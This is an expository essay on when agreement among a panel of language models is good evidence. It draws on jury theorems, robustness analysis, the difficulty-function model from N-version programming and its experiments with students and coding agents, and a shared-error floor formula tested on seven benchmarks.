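At p = 0.6, a vote of 2 to 0 gives 69%, as in the two-suspect case. List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, points out that, oddly, a vote of 507 to 493 is better evidence than a vote of 12 to 0, because only the margin matters. At p = 0.6, the formula gives 99.7% for the first and 99.2% for the second.

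Few people would trust a majority of 507 to 493, with good reason. A thousand independent voters who are each right 60% of the time should split roughly 600 to 400, and they would almost never split so evenly. Anyone who saw such a split should doubt that the voters are independent and 60% accurate before believing the majority. The same applies to a panel of language models, because we have to estimate their accuracy on the question and their independence from one another rather than assume them.

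### When every juror sees the same evidence

Dietrich and List (2002) argue in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* that Condorcet's independence assumption fails in an ordinary courtroom. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair onto a crime scene, every juror hears about the hair, and adding jurors doesn't make it less misleading.

In their model, the truth about the defendant influences the evidence, and the evidence influences the votes. The truth has no other route to the jurors. For each possible body of evidence there is an ideal reading, the verdict that a perfect interpreter would reach without knowing the truth. Each juror reaches the ideal reading with a probability greater than 1/2, and the jurors err independently once the evidence is fixed. The result then follows in three steps:

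1. Fix the evidence. The votes now satisfy Condorcet's assumptions, with the ideal reading in place of the truth.
2. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority reaches the ideal reading therefore approaches 1.
3. The ideal reading matches the truth only when the evidence isn't misleading, so the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

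Suppose the evidence misleads in 10% of cases, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and each juror reaches the ideal reading 80% of the time. A single juror is then right 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. A majority of eleven is right 89% of the time, and no jury of any size can exceed 90%. The difference from Condorcet's result is even larger for a unanimous vote. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, and eleven independent jurors who were each right 74% of the time all agreed, the probability that they were right would be about 99.999%. When the jurors share the evidence, it is 90%. In their 2004 version, Dietrich and List add that even an arbitrarily large jury may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In this example, no jury could do so if the court required 95% certainty.

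The limit can apply to language models even when their developers collect different text. The jurors in the jury model needn't all have seen the same things. One may have missed the defendant's smile and another may have misread it. The limit applies as long as everything the jurors use comes from one common pool. For language models, the pool might be whatever people have written about a topic. If most of that writing repeats a mistake, models trained on different parts of it can all learn the mistake.

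In Dietrich and List's jury model, the probability that a juror reaches the ideal reading of the evidence depends on the evidence. It might be 0.95 when the evidence is overwhelming and 0.55 when it is sparse or ambiguous. In a very large jury, the share of jurors in the majority approaches this probability. Someone who saw only the votes could therefore estimate how clearly the evidence pointed one way, though no single vote contains that information. Agreement thus reveals a property of the question, namely how readily the jurors, or the models, draw one conclusion from the evidence they have. This property can be high even when the evidence is misleading.

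### What to hold fixed

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voters share concepts and methods besides evidence, as well as circumstances such as noise or heat that affect judgement but have nothing to do with the question. The counterparts for language models are overlapping training text, similar training methods and the wording of the query.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, work out what we have to hold fixed before we can treat opinions as independent. If we hold nothing fixed, the votes of two competent jurors judging the same defendant aren't independent, because one guilty vote makes guilt more likely and therefore makes another guilty vote more likely. Condorcet's theorem, in its usual modern form, deals with this by holding the truth fixed. That isn't enough if sunny weather makes every juror more lenient, because even when we know the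 defendant is guilty, one vote to acquit suggests that the sun is shining and that other jurors will acquit too.

They hold fixed every common cause of the opinions, meaning any factor that influences more than one of them. They also hold fixed the true answer, because it isn't always a common cause. In a poisoning case, the jurors may learn that the defendant bought cyanide. The purchase affects their opinions and made the murder possible, but the murder itself has no effect on what they think. We still need to hold fixed whether the murder happened, because we want to know whether the jurors are independently right, which is different from whether they independently vote "guilty".

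Once all this is fixed, opinions that don't influence one another are independent, with a few exceptions. In one exception, two suspects will meet only if both leave home at noon, and a separate agent watches each suspect. Suppose we know that no meeting took place. If the first agent expected one, her suspect presumably left home, so the other suspect must have stayed in, and the second agent probably expected no meeting. One agent's opinion is therefore evidence about the other's, even though the agents share no common cause.

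For a panel, this means considering one query at a time, in a fixed wording, and also treating as given the shared training of the population the models come from. The difficulty function, the subject of the next section, relies on this kind of conditional independence. But making independence plausible in this way makes competence less plausible, a conflict that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the fundamental tension between the two assumptions. People may be right more often than not across all the questions they meet, but they won't be on every particular question, because some come with misleading evidence.

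Dietrich and Spiekermann divide problems into easy ones, which each voter gets right with a probability p above 1/2, and hard ones, where that probability is 1 − p. The majority in a large group is then almost always right on the easy problems and almost always wrong on the hard ones. As the group grows, its overall accuracy approaches the share of problems that are easy, so if 80% are easy, the majority is right about 80% of the time.

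They also warn that without this symmetry, adding voters can make the majority less accurate even when most problems are easy. Suppose 60% of problems are easy and each voter is right on 95% of those, but on only 45% of the rest. A single voter is right 75% of the time overall. The majority vote of a very large group would be right only 60% of the time, because it turns each voter's slight tendency towards error on the hard problems into near-certain error. Dietrich and Spiekermann's companion paper, *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013), reaches the more hopeful conclusion, from premises they consider defensible, that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups.

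These theorems cover questions with two possible answers, where all wrong votes go to the same answer. When there are many possible answers, a hard question produces a false consensus only if the errors also favor the same wrong answer.

### Independent lies

Scientists who build mathematical models of nature have argued about the same problem for decades. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, traces the debate to the population biologist Richard Levins, who wrote in 1966 about models so simplified that nobody could tell whether a result came from the biology or from the simplifications. Levins proposed comparing several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If they all lead to similar results, he wrote, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". His example was the principle that a poison killing both predators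 and prey will, other things being equal, leave more prey and fewer predators. Many models produce this result even though they make different assumptions about, for instance, whether prey can hide.

Philosophers call this method robustness analysis. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that the models in Levins's procedure cannot be independent, because the procedure requires them to share an assumption. If that assumption produces the result, finding the result in one model makes it more likely in the next. William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, set the weaker requirement that the methods fail independently. If they do, and each of n methods misleads us with probability p₀, all of them mislead us with probability p₀ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows.

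However, Wimsatt's formula gives the chance that all the sources fail, not the chance that an agreed result is wrong. Two independent sources that each fail 40% of the time both fail 16% of the time. With two suspects, they were wrong in 31% of the cases where they agreed, because that figure excludes the cases where they disagreed. The formula also leaves out the scattering of wrong answers, which reduced the 31% to 5% with ten suspects.

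Schupbach has a different complaint, that good science often fails Wimsatt's test. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He tried other kinds of pollen and then powdered minerals, and they all moved. These experiments were nearly identical apart from the particles, so if the water or the apparatus had made one of them misleading, it would probably have made the others misleading too. Yet the physicist Jean Perrin later used such experiments to argue that the motion came from unseen movements within the liquid, and Schupbach thinks he was right.

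### Ruling out a rival explanation

On Schupbach's account, each new experiment was valuable because it could rule out a rival explanation. Testing other pollens ruled out the possibility that Brown's first observation was due to the peculiar shape of one plant's pollen, and testing minerals ruled out a vital force in living matter. A new source of evidence adds support for a hypothesis if the hypothesis leads us to expect the same result from the new source, and a rival that hasn't yet been ruled out leads us to expect a different one. The sources can be the same in every respect except the one that matters to the rival.

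Suppose several language models agree on an answer, and we think there is a 60% chance that it is true, a 30% chance that the models copied an error from one encyclopedia, and a 10% chance that they made some other mistake. We then ask another model, and it agrees too. We assume it was certain to agree if the answer is true, and we guess that it had an even chance of agreeing if the others made some other mistake. If it learned from the same encyclopedia, it would also have repeated the copied error, so its agreement raises the probability that the answer is true only to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 63%. If its developer left that encyclopedia out of its training data and it would not otherwise have picked up the error, its agreement rules out the copied error and raises the probability to 0.60/0.65 ≈ 92%, even though the same number of models agree in both cases.

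A rival explanation of the agreement can be compatible with the answer being true. For example, all the models could have copied a true statement from the same encyclopedia. Schupbach treats such explanations as competitors too, because once copying accounts for the agreement, the agreement gives no further reason to believe the statement. Our confidence then depends on how far we trust the encyclopedia.

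In one of Schupbach's examples, a new source disagreed with earlier ones. Early electron microscope images of bacteria showed bag-shaped structures, which biologists named mesosomes. More images of samples prepared in the same way would have shown them again. When researchers varied the preparation, the structures did not appear consistently, and scientists concluded that the preparation had created them. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) likewise counts failure to find a robust result as a useful outcome of the method.

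Climate science is a harder case. Climate scientists often cite agreement among models as a reason for confidence, and one survey that Schupbach mentions found 118 articles doing so in six leading journals. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), Wendy Parker considered several arguments for this and found that none showed that agreement among the climate models of the time made a prediction likely to be true. Such models can share code and simplifying assumptions, so they can also share errors.

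Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, doubts that Schupbach's rule can help with climate models at all. Clouds are too small for a global climate model to simulate directly, so modellers use approximate equations, and different teams choose incompatible ones. Suppose two models with different cloud equations both predict strong warming. Harris argues that the rule applies only if they agree because the warming is real and both models track it for good reasons. If the cloud equations matter, at most one of the models can be right for good reasons, so that can't be why they agree. If the equations don't matter, the second model was bound to agree with the first, and its agreement rules nothing out.

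Harris thinks agreement might still count as evidence in such cases, and illustrates this with a murder inquiry. An investigator knows that exactly one of the people in Room A saw the murder and that the rest can only guess. If one after another names the same suspect, she should grow more confident, because the real witness is more likely to be among those who have spoken. Suppose there are four people and ten equally likely suspects, the witness is truthful, and the others guess at random. The probability that the suspect is guilty then rises from 10% to 32.5%, 55%, 77.5% and finally 100% as each person names him. In Room B, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer, so the answers after the first add no evidence.

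Room A is a counterexample to the rule as Schupbach states it, but a small change to the rule can accommodate it. His derivation treats the new source as nearly certain to agree if the hypothesis is true and nearly certain not to if the rival is. In Room A, after the first person has named the suspect, the second has a 17% chance of naming him too if he is guilty and a 7% chance if he isn't. Neither figure is close to certainty, but the first is about two and a half times the second, and that ratio raises the investigator's confidence. In Room B both chances are 100%, so the ratio is 1. A further source therefore supports the shared answer to the extent that the source was more likely to give that answer if the answer was right than if it was wrong. Schupbach's rule then becomes practical advice for finding such sources, which is to think of a way the others could all have gone wrong and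 look for a source that would not have gone wrong in that way.

A "different background" in a panel is best understood as one that can test a rival explanation for the models' agreement. Having a different developer is neither necessary nor sufficient. The four models that all read "APA" in a set of legal questions as the American Psychological Association may have agreed because that meaning dominates general text. A fifth general-purpose chatbot from another company would probably have given the same answer. A model trained mainly on legal documents could have exposed the problem, even if it came from the same company as one of the four and had the same architecture.

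The advice is harder to follow when the sources differ in many ways at once. Harris reports an objection by Ryan O'Loughlin that climate models vary in so many respects that their agreement doesn't eliminate any one rival explanation. Commercial language models have the same problem, and developers disclose so little that a user often can't tell which mistakes a second company's model would have avoided. Comparing two versions of one model, trained with and without a particular source, would be a cleaner test of whether an answer depends on that source, but it wouldn't guard against errors in the rest of the text they share.

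## Query difficulty as a failure rate across a population of models

Engineers of safety-critical software dealt with shared errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on each input, and a majority vote decides the output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed why programs written by teams who don't communicate need not fail independently, as early supporters of the method had tended to assume they would. The paper's model also gives an exact sense in which a panel of language models can measure a query's difficulty.

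### The difficulty function

A team could write many different programs to a given specification, each with some probability of being the one it does write. The *difficulty function* θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn at random from this population fails on input x. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the later work that the name comes from. For language models, x is a query and θ(x) is the probability that a model drawn at random from some population answers it wrongly. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so this probability covers both the choice of model and the randomness in its sampling.

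Eckhardt and Lee treat two separately written versions as two independent draws from the population. The chance that both fail then follows in four steps:

1. Fix the input x. Each version fails with probability θ(x), and one version's failure doesn't change the probability of the other's, so both fail with probability θ(x)².
2. Now let the input vary as it would in use. A single version fails with the average of θ(x) over all inputs, written E[θ].
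3. Two versions both fail with the average of θ(x)², written E[θ²].
4. The variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, is E[θ²] − E[θ]². Therefore

P(both fail) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

If the versions failed independently over the whole range of inputs, the probability that two fail together would be E[θ]² alone. The actual probability also includes the variance of θ, which is never negative, so two versions fail together at least as often as independence would predict. The two probabilities are equal only if every input that occurs is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under changing conditions. Half the time, both coins have a 40% chance of landing tails, and half the time, both have a 60% chance. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent.

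The teams in this model never influence each other. As in the earlier example of 200 hard queries among 1,000, failures are correlated only because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

Versions tend to fail together because difficulty varies across inputs, whatever its average level, so even very reliable programs can be far from independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of versions to fail. A single version fails about twice in 10,000 runs. If versions failed independently, a majority vote of five would fail less than once in a billion runs. Because difficulty varies, it takes seventeen versions to reach that rate.

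Voting makes matters worse on any input with θ above 0.5, just as it does on the hard problems in the jury theorems.

### Five inputs and four programs

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with a program that has five possible inputs. A team given the specification will write version A with a probability of 10%, B with 20%, C with 40% or D with 30%.

| Input | How often it occurs | Versions that fail | θ(x) |
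|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | none | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | A | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4% | B, C | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.45% | A, B, C | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.05% | D | 0.3 |

The difficulty of an input is the total probability of the versions that fail on it, which for input 4 is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. Weighting each difficulty by how often the input occurs gives a failure rate of 0.0058 for a single random version. Weighting the squared difficulties the same way gives 0.0037, the probability that two random versions fail together. If we assumed that the versions fail independently, we would square 0.0058 and get 0.0000336, which is too low by a factor of about 110.

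A second version is therefore worth having, since it lowers the failure rate by about a third, but it helps much less than it would if the two versions failed independently. Before either program runs, the second version has a 0.58% chance of failing. If the first fails, the input cannot have been input 1, and the chance that the second also fails rises to 64%.

### Different methods of development

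The model of Eckhardt and Lee assumes that both versions come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider teams that work by different methods, for instance with different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method makes some programs more likely and others less so, and therefore has its own difficulty function. For one version from method A and one from method B,

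P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. Suppose half of all inputs involve geometry and half involve dates. Programs built by method A fail on 40% of the geometry inputs and never on dates, while programs built by method B fail on 40% of the date inputs and never on geometry. Every program then fails 20% of the time. Two A programs both fail 8% of the time, compared with 4% if their failures were independent, and an A program and a B program never fail on the same input.

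So in theory, two versions can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming this in a real application, but they expect a weaker benefit. If two methods are equally reliable and differ at all in which inputs are hard for them, a pair with one version from each method will on average fail together less often than a pair from the same method. This benefit can disappear if one method is much less reliable than the other, and it does not always carry over to majority voting. In some constructed cases, three versions from different methods do worse than three from the same method.

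For language models, a "method" would be a way of building them. Two chatbots from rival companies may count as products of different methods or of nearly the same one, depending on how much their difficulty functions differ.

### Twenty-seven students and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson directly tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to evaluate fifteen geometric conditions from simulated radar points and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. All 27 then ran on the same million tests, and a program failed a test if any of its 241 output values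 differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

We can also estimate the terms in Eckhardt and Lee's formula from Knight and Leveson's counts. The average program failed on 702 tests in a million. Averaged over all possible pairs, two programs both failed on 13 tests in a million. If the programs failed independently, that rate would be the square of the average failure rate, which is only 0.5 in a million, so nearly all of the joint failures come from the variance term. A pair failed together about 26 times as often as independence predicts, but still only 1/54 as often as a single program failed.

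About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task prescribed. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and other students forgot one of these two cases. Students at both universities made the shared mistakes, and when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the task had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

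That fits the idea that some parts of a problem are hard for almost everyone. Alternatively, Knight and Leveson suggest, compilers and testing tend to catch unusual mistakes, so the mistakes that remain are disproportionately the common ones. Both explanations would produce the same difficulty function, because θ measures only how often finished programs fail on an input, regardless of how the faults arose or why they remained.

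Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive covariance between difficulty functions from these data. They found a negative covariance in another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived.

### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI systems that write and test code. They combined five agent systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which attempted one program. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million new random tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of these tests, compared with an expected 115.

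In the new experiment, 27 programs never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same tests. In 87 of the 121 pairs, the programs came from different agent systems.

Most of this overlap comes from one mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points lie almost on a line, that circle can be enormous even when a small one would contain them.

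The published counts are consistent if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests. In that case, the estimated difficulty is 18/48, or about 0.38, on each of those tests and close to zero on nearly all the others. Difficulty in this experiment depends almost entirely on whether one piece of geometry matters to the test.

Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the share that never failed rose from 56% to 68%. About 157 of the 387 failures were on the 419 hard tests. The remaining 230 were on other tests and came mostly from one very poor program. Voting removed almost all of the 230 but reduced the 157 only to 131. Most of the improvement therefore came from outvoting one bad program, and voting did little about the errors that many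 programs shared.

The agents' programs were individually more reliable than the students', averaging 387 failures against 702. Yet two randomly chosen agent programs both failed on about 57 tests in a million, compared with 13 for two student programs. This example shows how programs can become more reliable individually but less useful as checks on one another. The comparison is rough because the researchers generated their tests separately, and it covers only one specification.

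Ron and colleagues trace a smaller group of failures to ambiguity in the specification, which leaves unclear whether a program should test the angle at a point directly or through the complementary angle. The two procedures are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can differ in borderline cases, because the task treats nearly equal numbers as equal. Knight and Leveson had concluded that none of the shared faults in their experiment came from ambiguity. They blamed the cosine mistake, which also matters only in borderline comparisons of angles, on the students' weak grasp of numerical analysis. Whether such an input is hard or ambiguous depends partly on how much one thinks a specification should spell out. A high failure rate shows that the input is a problem, but not whether the problem is difficulty or ambiguity.

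A larger study suggests that the result extends beyond missile geometry. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages and with three styles of prompt. Majority voting among three or five programs achieved only 43–44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 24–27% when the same model had written all the programs. Varying the language or prompt style made much less difference than varying the model. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, changing the model altered the difficulty function somewhat more than changing the prompt, which left it largely the same.

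Nogueira and colleagues' independence baseline treats all tests in a category as equally likely to cause a failure. Eckhardt and Lee would therefore expect some of the shortfall even if the programs erred independently on each test. Nogueira and colleagues reduce this problem by analysing edge cases separately, but tests within each category can still differ in difficulty.

### Estimating the difficulty of a single query

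Littlewood and colleagues thought θ(x) was unlikely to be estimable for any particular input, because estimating it would take a great many independently developed programs. In *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), van der Meulen calculated difficulty functions from the archive of an online programming contest, which held more than 2.5 million programs written to over 1,500 specifications. With language models, such a collection already exists for almost any query, since anyone can put the same question to dozens of them.

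The natural estimate of θ(x) is the share of the panel that fails. If the n models in the panel are independent draws from the population, the standard error of this estimate, which is roughly how far it tends to be from the truth, is

√(θ(1 − θ)/n).

For a query with θ = 0.3, the standard error is about 0.23 with four models and 0.10 with twenty. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 84 models. With only four, the estimate is too imprecise to be of much use. About a quarter of the time, all four models would answer such a query correctly, and its estimated difficulty would be zero.

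A small panel estimates the average difficulty of a group of queries better than the difficulty of a single query, because the errors in the individual estimates partly cancel out. With four models, we can tell that one set of 1,000 questions is harder on average than another, even if the estimate for each question is poor. Two models per query are enough to estimate how much difficulty varies over a large set, provided we draw a new pair for each query, because E[θ²], the mean squared failure rate, is the rate at which two random models both fail the same query.

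Drawing more samples from the same models is of limited help. If four models each answer a query 100 times, we know quite precisely how often each one fails, but we still have only four models from the population. If every model either always gets the query right or always gets it wrong, the extra samples add nothing, and the standard error stays at 0.23. Many models are close to this case because they repeat their errors.

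The formula also assumes that the models are independent draws, which a panel of related models is not. Suppose twenty models consist of four base models and four derivatives of each, and every derivative fails exactly when its base model does. The panel then contains only four independent observations. In less extreme cases, let ρ be the average correlation between two models' failures on a fixed query, over the different panels that we might have assembled. The standard error becomes

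√(θ(1 − θ) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n).

With ρ = 0.2, twenty models give a standard error of 0.22, about the same as four independent models would. Adding more models can't reduce it below 0.20.

Researchers often express this as an effective number of models, n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this formula to nine models that judged how pairs of sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine are equivalent to 2.18 independent models. That figure can't be used directly in the standard error of θ, because Kohli measured the correlation across items, and it therefore includes the differences in difficulty that θ describes.

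This can make the effective number badly misleading. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that if we pool items with different true answers, an accurate model's judgements seem highly correlated because it answers both kinds correctly. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, but it compares their responses with a baseline that gives every software package the same probability. Any real difference between packages therefore counts as dependence between models.

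Kohli tried to account for difficulty by grouping items by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about them. Shuffling each model's errors within these groups left an average correlation of only 0.06, so difficulty measured this way explains little of the 0.391. But human disagreement may not match difficulty for models, so some of the remaining correlation could still come from items that are hard for models and easy for people.

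### Difficult for whom

In the example with five inputs, input 4 is the hardest, with a difficulty of 0.7, and input 5 has a difficulty of 0.3. Suppose the teams adopt a new way of working that raises the probability of version D to 70% and makes each of the other versions 10% likely. The difficulty of input 4 falls to 0.3 and that of input 5 rises to 0.7. Their order of difficulty has reversed, although the inputs, the specification and the four programs have not changed. Littlewood and colleagues accept this consequence and say that the difficulty of an input depends on the process that produces the programs.

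Van der Meulen's archive shows the same thing in practice. For a single contest problem, he calculated one difficulty function from the programs people first submitted and another from their final versions, in which they had corrected some mistakes.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) observes that there is no universal standard of difficulty: some examples are easy for humans and hard for models, others are hard for humans and easy for models, and some are hard only for certain models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) notes that difficulty also depends on what counts as success, because a task that is hard to solve in one attempt may be much easier when the model gets several.

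So θ is a property of a query together with a way of making models, but it is still real and not arbitrary. Similarly, it is a fact about chocolate that it is poisonous to dogs, even though it isn't poisonous to people. When we say that a query has a difficulty of 0.3, we need to name the population, because "chatbots on sale in December 2026" and "small open models that run on a laptop" would give different numbers and probably rank some queries differently. The result also depends on how we weight the models. A base model with fifty published derivatives will dominate the population if we count every model once, but not if we count every developer once.

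Whoever puts together a panel of models is also choosing a population, often without meaning to. If we care only about the four models on the panel, we can count how many fail and there is nothing to estimate. The standard errors matter when we want to draw a conclusion about models we haven't asked, and that conclusion depends on how well the four represent those models. Results from four large commercial chatbots may be a poor guide to how a specialised medical model would do.

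A panel can therefore measure how often models of a certain kind fail on a query, but not how hard the query is in itself or how hard it would be for a model trained on evidence that none of the population has seen. A single model's answer doesn't reveal this failure rate, although the evidence on confidence suggests that a single model may be able to guess it.

### Counting failures without an answer key

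So far we have assumed that we can recognise a failure. Knight and Leveson had a reference program to compare with, and so did Ron and colleagues. In most situations where someone would want to consult a panel, there is no such reference, and we can see only whether the answers match.

Software engineers have sometimes ignored this difference. Knight and Leveson describe a common argument that writing two versions of a program saves testers from working out the correct output for each test, because they can assume the output is correct whenever the versions agree. Two earlier experiments had relied on that assumption and would have missed any error that both versions shared.

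To see what agreement reveals about θ, let c again be the chance that two wrong answers match. For two independent draws from the population,

P(answers match) = (1 − θ)² + c · θ².

If wrong answers never match, then c = 0, and agreement falls steadily as difficulty rises. Two models agree 49% of the time on a query with θ = 0.3 and 9% of the time on one with θ = 0.7, so with enough models we could calculate the difficulty from the rate of agreement. On a yes-or-no query, wrong answers always match, so c = 1, and the rate of agreement is 58% at both difficulties. We then couldn't tell from agreement alone whether 30% or 70% of the population is wrong, however many models we used.

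## Shared wrong answers and the limit of agreement

Liu derived a formula for the *shared-error floor*, the share of queries on which every model in a panel gives the same wrong answer. No agreement score can flag those queries, because the models agree on them completely.

### Liu's three numbers

The formula uses three numbers:

- **a**, the mean accuracy of the models in the panel.
- **ρ**, the error correlation, averaged over all pairs of models.
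- **s**, the shared-wrong-answer rate, which is the probability that a model that errs gives the one wrong answer that other erring models also tend to give.

Liu then makes three assumptions about how the answers arise:

1. Each query has its own probability p that a model gets it right. Across queries, p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1, with mean a.
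2. Once the query is fixed, each model is right with probability p, independently of the others.
3. A model that errs gives the common wrong answer with probability s, and otherwise a wrong answer that no other model gives.

The first two are Eckhardt and Lee's model of difficulty, with θ = 1 − p and a particular shape for how difficulty varies. A number k sets how tightly p clusters around its mean a, and the variance of p is a(1 − a)/(k + 1). Dividing that variance by a(1 − a) gives the correlation between two models' failures, ρ = 1/(k + 1). So k = 1/ρ − 1, a relation that *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) also derives for correlated votes. If ρ is close to 0, all queries are about equally hard. If ρ is close to 1, the models are either all right or all wrong on almost every query.

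For a panel of M models,

floor = sᴹ × E[(1 − p)ᴹ].

The second factor is the chance that all M models err, averaged over queries. The first is the chance that, having erred, they all give the common wrong answer. With a Beta distribution, the second factor is a product of M terms:

E[(1 − p)ᴹ] = (1 − a)k/k × [(1 − a)k + 1]/(k + 1) × … × [(1 − a)k + M − 1]/(k + M − 1).

Each term is the probability that one more model errs, given that all the models before it have erred.

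### Four models that agree

Suppose four models have a mean accuracy of 0.7 and an error correlation of 0.3, which makes k about 2.33. The first term is then 0.30, the first model's error rate. The other three are 0.51, 0.62 and 0.69, the probabilities that the second, third and fourth models err when all the models before them have erred. Multiplying the four terms gives 6.6%, the share of queries on which all four models err, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. By the same calculation for right answers, all four are right on about 40% of queries, compared with 24% under independence.

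How much a unanimous answer is worth then depends on s.

| Shared-wrong-answer rate s | All four right | All four give the same wrong answer | Share of unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 0.17% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 4.3% | 10% |

Four matching answers look the same to a user in both cases, although the risk of error is more than twenty times higher in one than in the other. In the two-witness calculation, the chance that two wrong answers match would be s², which is 0.16 in the first row and 0.81 in the second.

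Adding models reduces the risk in this example. With eight models and s = 0.9, about 4% of unanimous answers are wrong, though the panel is unanimous on only 29% of queries, down from 45%. Adding models improves a majority vote less. As the panel grows, the majority's error rate on yes-or-no queries approaches the share of hard queries, those on which a single model is more likely to be wrong than right, as in the jury theorems and in *Odds Law* (2026). For the accuracy and correlation used here, that share is about 23%, not far below a single model's overall error rate of 30%.

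### Seven benchmarks

Liu tested the formula on a panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each from a different company. Each model answered every question once. The benchmarks were GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500, OlympiadBench and two years of AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate science) and MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge).

| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy of the panel's vote | Accuracy the formula predicts | Unanimous | Right when unanimous | Floor |
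|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 97.3% | 97.5% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 1.4% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.6% | 95.9% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 73.4% | 75.9% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% |
| AIME-2024 | 30 | 70.0% | 75.6% | 33.3% | 100% | 0% |
| AIME-2025 | 30 | 43.3% | 53.1% | 20.0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPQA | 198 | 36.9% | 38.1% | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 45.8% | 46.1% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% |

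For these predictions, Liu replaced the single rate s with a list of rates for the most common wrong answer, the second most common and so on. The change mattered most on MMLU-Pro, where the formula predicted a floor of 41.1% with the single rate and 15.5% with the list. With the list, the formula missed the vote's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average and the floor by 0.9 points.

The fit is good given that Liu did not tune the formula to the votes, but the inputs came from the same questions as the results. In a stricter test, the list of rates came from the other six benchmarks, and the average error was 2.4 points. Accuracy and error correlation still came from the benchmark being predicted, so predicting a panel's reliability in a new field requires questions from that field with known answers. Liu estimates that a few hundred are enough.

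The predicted accuracy was also too high on all seven benchmarks, possibly because the formula counts every tie as a win for the right answer. In the example with four models and s = 0.4, it gives the vote 89% accuracy, while breaking ties at random would give 82%. The largest errors were on the AIME sets, where the panel was often split.

The floor is a share of all questions, so it can understate the risk of relying on unanimous answers. On GPQA the floor was only 3%, but the panel was unanimous on just 26 questions, and the grader marked six of those answers (23%) wrong. On MMLU-Pro, it marked 30% of unanimous answers wrong. All 16 unanimous answers on AIME were right, but that is a small sample. If one unanimous answer in ten were wrong, there would still be a 19% chance that all 16 would be right.

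Liu describes the floor as near zero in mathematics and higher in science. The table only partly supports this, because OlympiadBench, which Liu classes as mathematics, had a higher floor than GPQA.

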